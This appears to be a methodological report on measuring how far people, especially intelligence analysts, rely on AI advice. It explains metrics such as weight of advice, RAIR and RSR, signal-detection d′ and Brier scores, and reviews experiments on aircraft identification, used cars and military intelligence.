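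The choice made little difference in those studies because few cases were affected. It may matter more when analysts estimate probabilities, because moving past the advice can then be correct. The usual argument for a ceiling of 1 is that nobody has reason to give advice more than its full weight, which is sensible for the distance between two cities but not always for a probability. Suppose that, before anyone looks, a vehicle is as likely to be a launcher as not. An analyst reaches 60% from the tracks around it, and the software reaches 70% from its shape alone. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they justify about 78%. An analyst who combined them correctly would have a WOA of 1.8, and most of the rules above would alter or delete her answer. Researchers who use WOA for probabilities should keep the original values and show whether their results survive different rules.

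**The same average WOA can come from different behaviour.** An average of 0.3 could come from ten analysts who each move 30% of the way towards the advice, or from seven who ignore it and three who adopt it completely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits Soll and Larrick with this warning. The difference matters to an agency because, in the second case, three analysts may be passing on the software's estimates without examining them, and training all ten to give the software a little less weight would not fix that. A study should report how many answers have a WOA of 0, of 1 and in between, both for the group and for each analyst.

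A study of working analysts should also be slow to exclude people who always ignore the advice or always adopt it completely, because they might be the most important people in the sample. Bogert and colleagues excluded 14 such people from their first experiment, which may be reasonable when participants are online workers who could be clicking through a task for money.

### Asking for a first answer or showing the advice at once

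The switch fraction and weight of advice (WOA) both require a first answer, given before seeing the advice. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of a television game show and guessed which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and either kept their own or switched.

But giving a first answer can change how people behave. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked for first answers to reduce overreliance, and He and colleagues describe this as more effective than simple explanations of the AI's advice. A study that asks for first answers may therefore underestimate how readily analysts accept labels at work. Both He and colleagues and Bogert and colleagues also showed participants their first answer again when they gave the second. This saves participants from remembering their first answer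 but may encourage them to defend it.

The timing of advice can also affect accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2024) in which people watched videos from another game show and predicted whether contestants would cooperate. Warnings from an algorithm helped more when they appeared before the video than after it.

First answers may also stop being independent of the AI as a study goes on. In Bogert and colleagues' first experiment, people who received an algorithm's advice and people who received the crowd's began with similar confidence and spent similar time on the first photograph. But over the whole experiment, those with the algorithm were more confident in their first guesses and spent less time on each photograph, perhaps because they put less effort into a first guess when they knew an algorithm's answer was coming. Bhattacharya and colleagues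 avoided this by collecting all five of a participant's first guesses before showing any of the AI's. Researchers could do the same with analysts, although an analyst who has looked at 200 images may not remember the first one when the AI's label for it appears.

If researchers show the advice immediately, as real tools do, they cannot record participants' answers from before they saw it, so they need a randomly assigned comparison group that does the same work without the AI. Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, used such a group in a study of a data-analysis tool. Participants chose which of 33 variables to use in a business report, and some could ask for suggestions. The median participant chose 6 variables without suggestions and 10.5 with suggestions from an unnamed source. The suggestions clearly had an effect, but researchers cannot tell from the totals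 how often people accepted a suggestion they would otherwise have passed over.

Berger and colleagues needed a figure of that kind. They were comparing the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises a person, with one in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks any tie. To explain the difference in accuracy, they had to know how often people accept advice that contradicts them. In six of their ten datasets, the same people had judged cases with and without AI, so they could count the changes directly. In the other four they inferred acceptance from a comparison group, case by case:

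**inferred acceptance = (disagreement without advice − disagreement with advice) ÷ disagreement without advice**

Suppose the software labels a vehicle a launcher. Among 50 analysts who do not see the label, 20 say the vehicle is something else, so 40% disagree with the software. Among another 50 who see the label from the start, 10 disagree, or 20%. The advice has removed half of the disagreement, so the inferred acceptance rate is 50%. This rate estimates the same quantity as a switch fraction, although no analyst in the experiment changed an answer.

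The calculation assumes that no analyst who would have agreed with the software changes their answer after seeing its label. Some might, if they distrust the software enough. Suppose 3 of the 30 who would have said "launcher" switch to another answer when they see that the software also labeled it "launcher". If 10 analysts disagree with the software in total, the other 7 must be among the 20 who would have disagreed without seeing the label, so 13 of those 20 accepted the advice. The true rate is 65%, but the formula still gives 50%.

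Small groups cause a different problem, because chance can create the appearance of acceptance where there is none. If people disagree with the AI more often when they see its advice than when they do not, the formula gives a negative number, which Berger and colleagues set to zero. In one of their datasets, only five people judged each hotel review without help, so one group might contain two dissenters and the other only one, purely by chance. If the group with advice has one dissenter and the comparison group has two, the inferred acceptance is 50%. If the numbers are reversed, it is zero. Because the rule removes only negative results, these chance differences do not cancel out over many reviews.

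Another of their rules has the opposite effect. When everyone in the comparison group already agrees with the AI, there is no disagreement to remove, and they count acceptance as zero instead of leaving the case out. It is hard to know which effect is larger, but researchers can reduce both by adding up disagreements across many images before dividing, or by having more people judge each image.

An inferred rate also describes a group, not its individual members. An acceptance rate of 50% could mean that every analyst switches to the advice half the time, or that half of them always switch. To find out which, an agency would have to ask at least some of its analysts for an answer before they see the advice.

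## Separating good reliance from bad when the right answer is known

Researchers who know what each vehicle was can check whether an analyst was right to change her answer. Analyst A switched to the software's label on 38 of the 68 images where it contradicted her. Suppose the label was right on 40 of these and wrong on 28, and that she switched on 26 of the 40 and 12 of the 28.

Analyst B judges the same 200 images, gives the same first answers and also switches 38 times, but he switches to 34 right labels and only 4 wrong ones. His agreement fraction (85%) and switch fraction (56%) are the same as Analyst A's, yet he finishes with 178 right answers (89%) and she finishes with 162 (81%). The software alone was right on 160, so Analyst A's checking gives the agency only two more right answers than accepting every label would.

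### Eight outcomes and three ways of scoring them

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers score these combinations in three ways, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Analyst A | Analyst B |
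|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial underreliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance | 26 | 34 |
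| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance | 12 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 16 | 24 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not scored | Detrimental underreliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial reliance | 120 | 120 |

The two analysts' counts differ only in the four rows where the first answer and the advice conflict. The two rows with zeros are for cases where an analyst abandons an answer that the software also gave.

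### Overreliance and underreliance rates

The traditional view ignores the first answer and compares the advice with the final one:

**overreliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all cases of wrong advice**

**underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all cases of right advice**

The software mislabeled 40 images, and Analyst A's final answer matched its label on 24 of them, so her overreliance is 60%. It labeled 160 correctly, and she rejected its label on 14 of those, so her underreliance is 9%. Analyst B's overreliance is 40%, and underreliance is 4%.

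These rates don't require a first answer from the analyst, so researchers can use them when the advice appears with the image from the start. The overreliance rate also measures the share of the software's mistakes that end up in reports, which matters to the agency's customers. For Analyst A, that share is six in ten.

The 60% is a misleading measure of Analyst A's behaviour, though, because on 12 of those 24 images she had already made the same mistake before she saw the label. If she had ignored the software, her overreliance rate would still have been 12/40, or 30%. The rate therefore depends partly on how good an analyst is at the task and on whether she and the software tend to get the same images wrong, so a trainee could have a high rate without ever changing an answer.

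### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023 to deal with this problem. It leaves out every case in which the first answer matched the advice, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, researchers cannot infer reliance from those. Two measures cover the rest:

**relative AI reliance (RAIR) = changes to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right**

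**relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong**

Analyst A's RAIR is 26/40, or 65%, and her RSR is 16/28, or 57%. Analyst B's are 34/40, or 85%, and 24/28, or 86%.

A study has to report both measures, because an analyst who always switches has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and one who never switches has the reverse. People who switch without regard to whether the advice is right have an RAIR and an RSR that add up to about 100%. For example, someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement will get about 50% on both. Analyst A's scores add up to 122%, so she did a little better than switching blindly, and Analyst B's add up to 171%.

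The share of right first answers that Analyst A gave up is 1 − RSR, or 12/28 (43%). Her overreliance rate is 60% because it also includes, in both the numerator and the denominator, the 12 mistakes that she and the software made independently. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares one study's overreliance rate with another's 1 − RSR will see a difference that may have nothing to do with the participants.

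This mistake is easy to make because of the names. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) uses "over-reliance" for a rate calculated only on disagreements. In the study, doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI, and rated their trust in it after every case. When the AI's diagnosis contradicted their own, the doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. By this formula, Analyst A's overreliance is 43%. The formula matches 1 − RSR only for yes-or-no questions. The doctors chose among four diagnoses, so some may have switched from one wrong answer to another, and RSR would leave out those cases.

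RAIR and RSR also rest on fewer cases than the other measures. Analyst A's RSR comes from 28 images and has a margin of error of about 18 points. The problem gets worse as software improves. If the software were wrong on only 10 images out of 200, an analyst would have at most 10 chances to keep a right answer. Researchers can include more images that the software gets wrong, but participants may then notice that it is worse than the system they use at work and become more careful.

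### The dominance view

Only 2 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023. This view focuses on a system's influence on people and whether that influence helps or harms their decisions. Researchers mostly apply it to high-stakes work.

Analyst A's 26 changes to right labels are "beneficial over-reliance" in this view but appropriate in the traditional view. "Over-reliance" here means only that she deferred to the software, and "beneficial" describes the result.

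The view is useful because it counts gains and losses separately. The labels changed Analyst A's answer from wrong to right on 26 images and from right to wrong on 12, a net gain of 14 that raised her accuracy from 74% to 81%. Software that corrected 14 answers and introduced no errors would have produced the same accuracy. An agency might still prefer that software, especially if some of the 12 new errors were crane trucks that she had first identified correctly and then reported as launchers.

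### Telling good advice from bad, and readiness to accept it

An analyst can raise her RAIR just by accepting more labels, but her RSR will then usually fall. Signal detection theory can separate this general readiness to accept labels from the ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Psychologists have long used it to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, where an operator may report many real blips because he sees well or because he reports nearly everything.

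Berger and colleagues apply it to advice. Following right advice that contradicts one's first answer is a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. For yes-or-no questions, the hit rate is therefore RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. The method converts each rate to a *z* score, its position on a standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

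**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

The first result, *d′*, measures discrimination, or how well people tell right advice from wrong. It is 0 if they follow both equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The second, *c*, measures their readiness to accept advice. It is negative if they tend to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it.

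Analyst A has a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 43%, which give a *d′* of 0.57 and a *c* of −0.10. Analyst B has a *d′* of 2.10 and a *c* of 0.02. The two are almost equally ready to accept a label, and they differ almost entirely in how well they tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

Suppose Analyst A's supervisor tells her to trust the software more. She then accepts 32 of the 40 right labels and 17 of the 28 wrong ones. Her RAIR rises from 65% to 80%, but her RSR falls from 57% to 39%. Her *d′* is still 0.57, while her *c* has changed to −0.56. She gets 163 images right instead of 162.

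Across their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who were wrong switched to right advice in 34% of cases, and people who were right kept their answer against wrong advice in 80%. With these averages, the formulas give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, which means that people were not very good at choosing which advice to take and were reluctant to take any.

The remedy varied between datasets. In one, people trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time without help. The AI was right 87% of the time, so they could have gained a lot just by accepting more of its advice. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive or negative were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their readiness to accept its advice was already close to neutral, so accepting more of it would not have helped much unless they also got better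 at spotting its mistakes. An agency that measured only switching could not tell which of these situations its analysts were in. It also cannot assume that explanations will improve discrimination, because Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in *d′* or *c* in the datasets where the AI explained its advice.

The value of a high RAIR or RSR also depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. In the tie-breaking arrangement that Berger and colleagues tested, the tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, compared with 34% for people who received its advice. But they rejected it in 47% of disagreements where it was wrong, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. The arrangement was still more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because the AI was right in 77% of cases. With a less accurate AI, the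 same behaviour could have lowered accuracy.

Signal detection also has a practical limit when an analyst never follows wrong advice, because her false-alarm rate is then zero and *d′* is infinite. Researchers usually add half a case to each count to avoid this, but with 10 or 20 disagreements per analyst, that adjustment can noticeably change the result. It is safer to calculate *d′* for analysts who have judged many images, and to publish the counts.

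### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

All these measures treat every mistake alike, whether or not it could be seen in the image. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people's scores with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is and draws the best conclusion from the same information.

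They define reliance as the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. Overreliance means switching more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and underreliance means switching less often. These definitions don't consider whether the person switched in the right cases. The software was right in 40 of Analyst A's 68 disagreements with it, so somebody who could recognise every mistake would switch in 59% of them. She switched in 56%, which makes her slightly underreliant by this definition, even though she missed 24 of the software's 40 total mistakes.

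Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definitions produce contradictions of this kind. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. But when researchers look for the cause, they often find that people accepted wrong advice, and conclude that people should have followed it less. Both conclusions can be true if people follow the AI in the wrong cases.

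The method compares a person's score with several others. For the 200 images, they are:

| Way of deciding | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 148 |
| Always accept the label | 160 |
| Analyst A | 162 |
| Analyst B | 178 |
| Switch 38 times, always in the best cases | 186 |
| Switch as often as needed, always in the best cases | 188 |

Even the ideal decision-maker misses 12 images, because the analysts and the software made the same mistake on those and the method allows a choice only between their two answers. The most that anyone can gain over the better of the two simple policies is 188 − 160, or 28 images. Guo and colleagues divide losses by this possible gain:

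**reliance loss = (best possible score − best score with the same number of switches) ÷ possible gain**

**discrimination loss = (best score with the same number of switches − actual score) ÷ possible gain**

Both analysts have a reliance loss of 2/28, or 7%, because both switched 38 times when 40 would have been best. Analyst A's discrimination loss is 24/28, or 86%, and Analyst B's is 8/28, or 29%. Analyst A needs help recognising which labels are wrong, since teaching her to accept more or fewer labels would gain her very little.

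However, the ideal decision-maker in this example is too good, because nobody could detect some of the software's mistakes from the images. The best achievable score may be well below 188. When every case is different, a calculation from the experiment's own data almost inevitably treats the ideal decision-maker as if they knew the answers, so Guo and colleagues use it as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker learn only what is best for each group. A study of analysts should report both limits.

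The score can also weight some errors more heavily than others. If an agency considers a missed launcher five times as bad as a false report of one, it can penalize misses five times as heavily. An analyst who accepts the software's doubtful launcher labels may then be relying on it sensibly.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law school entrance test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice had not improved their scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that it had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people had switched to the AI's answer more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, so a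 general warning to be more sceptical would probably have helped little.

Another reanalysis, of the hotel-review experiment, found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. An experiment like that cannot show whether people and software do better together, however carefully researchers measure reliance. It could still be used to compare displays. People who were told the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its judgment, but a smaller discrimination loss.

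In the last of the three, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and they made better use of the advice when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no. If the same is true of analysts, a study that only lets them answer "launcher" or "not a launcher" may make them look worse at using advice than they are.

### More accurate without better judgment

An experiment with used cars shows how easily an improvement in accuracy can be mistaken for an improvement in judgment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the cars' prices were reasonable or too high. They received advice from an AI that had examined each car's photographs and specifications and was right on 75% of the cars. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Other groups also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from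 the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

The group that saw everything was right on 66.9% of cars, compared with 61.8% for the group that saw only the overall verdict. The rates behind those figures are less encouraging. The share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. In signal detection terms, *d′* barely moved, from about 0.31 to 0.38, while *c* went from about −0.31 to −0.56. (Participants gave no first answers, so these figures cover all cars and also reflect how well people could judge prices themselves. They are not comparable with Analyst A's.)

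People had mostly become more willing to agree with the AI, which raised their accuracy because the AI was right three times out of four. If it had been right on only half the cars, the same behaviour would have raised accuracy only from 55.8% to 56.4%. Every group was also less accurate than the AI would have been alone.

The fall in overrides is less certain than the rise in adherence, because each participant saw only four cars on which the AI was wrong. Overrides on those cars did not differ by a statistically significant amount among the four groups. But when Mishra and colleagues compared everyone who saw the separate verdicts with everyone who did not, overrides were significantly lower among those who saw them (35.8% versus 41.9%).

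The change came entirely from cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed, and seeing a conflict changed almost nothing. When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed 80.0% of the right advice, up from 70.8%, but overrode only 25.0% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%. Yet Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them whether its verdicts agreed or not. Launcher software that shows its readings of a photograph and a radar image side by side could have the same effect. Analysts would probably follow it more when the readings matched, so before using such a display, an agency should find out whether matching readings are right more often.

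### Identifying aircraft with 9,000 members of the public

Two experiments used a task closer to an imagery analyst's. In the larger one, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the identifying features partly or completely covered.

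After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested. In about one round in nine, participants received no recommendation and could not revise their answer, so those rounds cannot serve as a no-advice control.

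The main outcome was whether participants switched at all, which they did in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, switching depended on participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background switched 20% of the time, that the rate peaked at 25% among those with more, and that it dropped to 16% among those with the most. They interpreted this as aversion to algorithms among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better-judged reliance among those who know a lot.

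Switching alone cannot support that interpretation. Participants had averaged only 2.65 right answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing, which meant that many of them needed correcting. An increase in switching from 20% to 25% could come entirely from people replacing wrong answers with right ones.

A figure in the appendix does distinguish good switches from bad. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. On the same measure, Analyst A scores 26/38, or 68%, and Analyst B 34/38, or 89%. The figure is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps, but the measure leaves out correct advice that people rejected, so someone who switched only once, and correctly, would score 100% no matter how much correct advice they had rejected.

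### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Mean trust scores were almost the same, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. But the cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public.

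Kahn and colleagues compared errors in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, and counted only rounds where the advice came from an AI. The cadets switched to wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). A second analysis covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The adjusted rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

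The rates doubled because the denominator changed. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the sample sizes suggest that the 516 cadet rounds and 1,592 public rounds also include those in which it agreed. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and AI advice appeared in about 44% of rounds, so about 519 of the cadets' rounds had advice. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580. Because the advice was right about half the time, it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of participants' skill. Only about 260 of the cadets' rounds would then have qualified.

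If half of the 516 rounds had wrong advice, the cadets' 20 errors come to 7.8% of those rounds, and the public's 143 errors come to 18.0%. Both are very close to the adjusted rates, which is further evidence that the totals cover all AI-advised rounds.

Only people whose first answer was right could switch to wrong advice, so these switches can also be measured as a share of right first answers. The cadets were right more often than the public. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the cadets gave up about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public gave up about 35%. These estimates are rough because practice had no time limit.

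| Switches to wrong advice as a share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimated) | about 10% | about 35% |

The cadets did better whichever denominator is used. But an agency that went by the 3.9% figure would be far too optimistic about what happens when its software is wrong.

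The denominator matters even more for what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice. They report it in 229 of the cadets' rounds (44.4%) and 718 of the public's (45.1%). They conclude that people reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

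The counts are too high to be real rejections. Only about 258 of the cadets' rounds would have had right advice. For cadets to have rejected it in 229 of them, their first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of those rounds, yet they had been right 77% of the time during practice. Most of the 229 were probably rounds in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. This method would count a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly as averse to algorithms in half of the rounds. If so, the near-identical rates of 44% and 45% mainly reflect how seldom both groups switched answers, and don't show how often either group rejected a correction it needed.

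The overall switch rates are also unclear. The paper's tables give 0.14 for the cadets and 0.23 for the public, but its text gives 0.065 and 0.116. The figures in the text are about half those in the tables, possibly because of another difference in what was counted. The cadets switched less than the public in both sets of figures.

Kahn and colleagues also found that the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (0.085) as when they read that it was still being tested (0.046). The public switched about equally often in both cases (0.117 and 0.114). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of better calibration. In this experiment, though, advice from the well-tested source was no more likely to be right, so following it more often could not improve the cadets' accuracy, although paying attention to test results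 is a good habit in an officer. Researchers would need the cadets' RAIR and RSR to find out whether the cadets could tell right advice from wrong, and could calculate both from the eight counts for each group.

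## Measuring reliance when the right answer is unknown

Researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR only if they know what each vehicle really was. But analysts often work on questions that nobody can answer with certainty, such as why a military unit moved or what a foreign leader will decide. A researcher can use a substitute for the missing answers, such as the views of experienced analysts, or choose a design that doesn't need answers. The choice limits what the study can claim about reliance.

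### Why many intelligence judgments cannot be scored

Suppose an analyst, with help from an AI, reports that a missile brigade will probably move closer to the border and that its commander wants to deter a neighbouring state. Later events may show whether the first judgment was right, though perhaps not for a year, and it may never become clear what the commander wanted.

Vague wording makes scoring harder. Two fair-minded people could watch the brigade move 20 kilometres and disagree about whether it had moved "closer" in the sense the analyst meant. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that, during planning for the 1961 invasion of Cuba, military advisers put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favourable. If an AI had written that phrase, researchers could not easily say whether Kennedy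 had followed its advice or misread it.

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If the government reads the analyst's report and threatens to respond, the brigade may stay where it is. The forecast then looks wrong, and a study would count the analyst who accepted it from the AI as overreliant, even though the warning may have worked.

Even an agency's own files can contain the software's errors. A database may list a vehicle as a launcher only because another analyst accepted the software's label last year. If that label was wrong, researchers who treated the entry as the truth would score agreement with the software as correct and count an analyst's correction as underreliance.

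Agencies could check how some of their forecasts turned out, but most do not, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) gives several reasons: analysts seldom state probabilities as numbers, agencies do not routinely record outcomes, and some officials may fear what a scorecard would show.

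Most analysts therefore lack feedback about the right answer. Such feedback can help people judge an AI's input, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). An experiment that reveals the answers as it goes along gives participants feedback that most analysts don't get.

### Forecasts that events settle

When events do settle a forecast, researchers usually measure its accuracy with the Brier score:

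**Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²**

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An analyst who gave a 75% chance to an event that happened scores (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625. If the event did not happen, she scores 0.5625. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score, so *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives 0.125 for a 75% forecast of an event that happened.

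To study reliance, researchers can score an analyst's forecasts before and after she sees the AI's. Suppose she starts at 30%, the AI says 70% and she settles on 50%. Moving improves her score from 0.49 to 0.25 if the event happens, and worsens it from 0.09 to 0.25 if it doesn't. Researchers can't tell from one event whether she was wise to move, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, but they can tell from the average over a few hundred forecasts.

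Only part of an agency's work produces forecasts of this kind. Mandel and Barnes reviewed reports written between 2005 and 2011 by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The internal versions gave numerical probabilities.

| Judgments | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts with no "if" attached | 2,315 |
| Those with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
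| Those with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Those in the final analysis | 1,514 |

The final analysis covers 39% of the judgments. A quarter of the original total were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event, which have no later outcome to score. Resolved forecasts can show whether an AI made analysts better or worse at forecasting, but not how it affected their explanations.

The Canadian forecasts were very accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split this average into three parts:

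**average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error**

**0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016**

Uncertainty depends on the events, and its value of 0.240 is the score a forecaster would get by giving the events' overall frequency as the probability every time. Discrimination here means how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not, whereas in the previous section it meant telling good advice from bad. Calibration error is the mismatch between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred.

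Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts to more extreme points on the same scale, for example from 75% to 90%, the typical mismatch fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. An AI that only made these analysts more confident would probably have improved their Brier scores without giving them any new information about the Middle East. A study should report the three parts of the Brier score as well as the total.

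Researchers can sometimes make vague forecasts testable by rewriting them as specific questions. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, drew 99 questions from 41 US intelligence reports. To illustrate the method, they turn an invented passage about a growing risk of internal violence into a question about whether, before a set date, clashes between two groups will kill at least 100 people in a week. Anyone can check the answer, but the question is narrower than the original warning.

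They also asked experienced analysts to read the reports and state the probability each one implied. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the answers differed by 50 percentage points or more. If an AI's advice is as vague as these reports, researchers cannot measure how far an analyst moved towards it. They should have the AI state a probability, or ask each analyst what probability she took the advice to mean.

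Stastny and Lehner's main finding was that an internal prediction market, in which intelligence staff bet points on events, was more accurate than the reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) objected that such a market may attract people who are better at forecasting. The same objection applies to any study that compares analysts who chose to use an AI tool with analysts who did not.

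### Past cases and invented ones

Researchers who cannot wait for events can use a past case whose outcome is known. They give participants the documents that were available at the time, add advice from an AI, and compare the answers with the outcome, which lets them calculate RAIR and RSR. The main danger is that participants may remember the case, and a language model may have been trained on accounts of it. Researchers also know the outcome when they choose the documents, so they may leave out the false leads that made the case hard.

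An invented case avoids the problem of memory because its writers decide what is true. They can also decide which of the AI's statements are wrong. Planting mistakes in a machine-written draft gives researchers a similar answer key, but only for those passages. However, an invented case usually contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a working analyst seldom knows whether the decisive document exists. A study of either kind can show whether people recognise bad advice, but how well its findings apply to live problems depends on how closely the cases resemble them.

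### Expert panels and the Bundeswehr experiment

A panel of experienced analysts can supply an answer when neither events nor case-writers can. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) used this method at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a German armed forces university.

The 29 participants were soldiers aged 20 to 33, recruited from a master's programme in intelligence. Each had 30 minutes to analyse 50 news articles about the April 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, which killed at least 86 people. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said ordinary bombs had hit an insurgent store of the gas. About a third of the articles were directly useful, and the rest mentioned the attack only in passing or not at all. Participants had to cite a source for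 every answer so they could not rely on guesses or memory.

Nitzl and colleagues randomly assigned 14 participants an AI tool that answered questions about the articles, summarised them and highlighted names and places. The other 15 had the same interface with an ordinary keyword search. Everyone spent 25 minutes answering questions and five minutes rating how likely some statements were to be true.

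Nitzl and colleagues decided what counted as correct using the answers of seven military intelligence experts, who completed the same tasks without AI or a time limit and took 3 hours 49 minutes on average. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Questions | Average score with AI | Average score without AI | *p* |
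|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 18.2 | 11.5 | 0.007 |
| Task 1 (short factual answers) | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| Task 3 (short factual answers) | 3.6 | 2.1 | below 0.001 |
| Task 4 (longer factual answers) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.061 |
| Task 6, first part (longer factual answers) | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.053 |
| Task 2 (argument) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.365 |
| Task 5 (argument) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.219 |
| Task 6, second part (argument) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.378 |

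The AI group did clearly better on the short factual questions. The evidence is thin for Nitzl and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit shrinks as questions become more complex. On task 5 and the second part of task 6, the AI group's average was more than 70% higher than the other group's, a larger proportional gain than on either of the short factual tasks. Scores on these questions varied too much for a study of 29 people to distinguish a real gain from chance. Both groups also ran short of time towards the end.

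The AI group's likelihood ratings were also somewhat closer to the experts' (*p* = 0.047), but its members were no more confident in their ratings.

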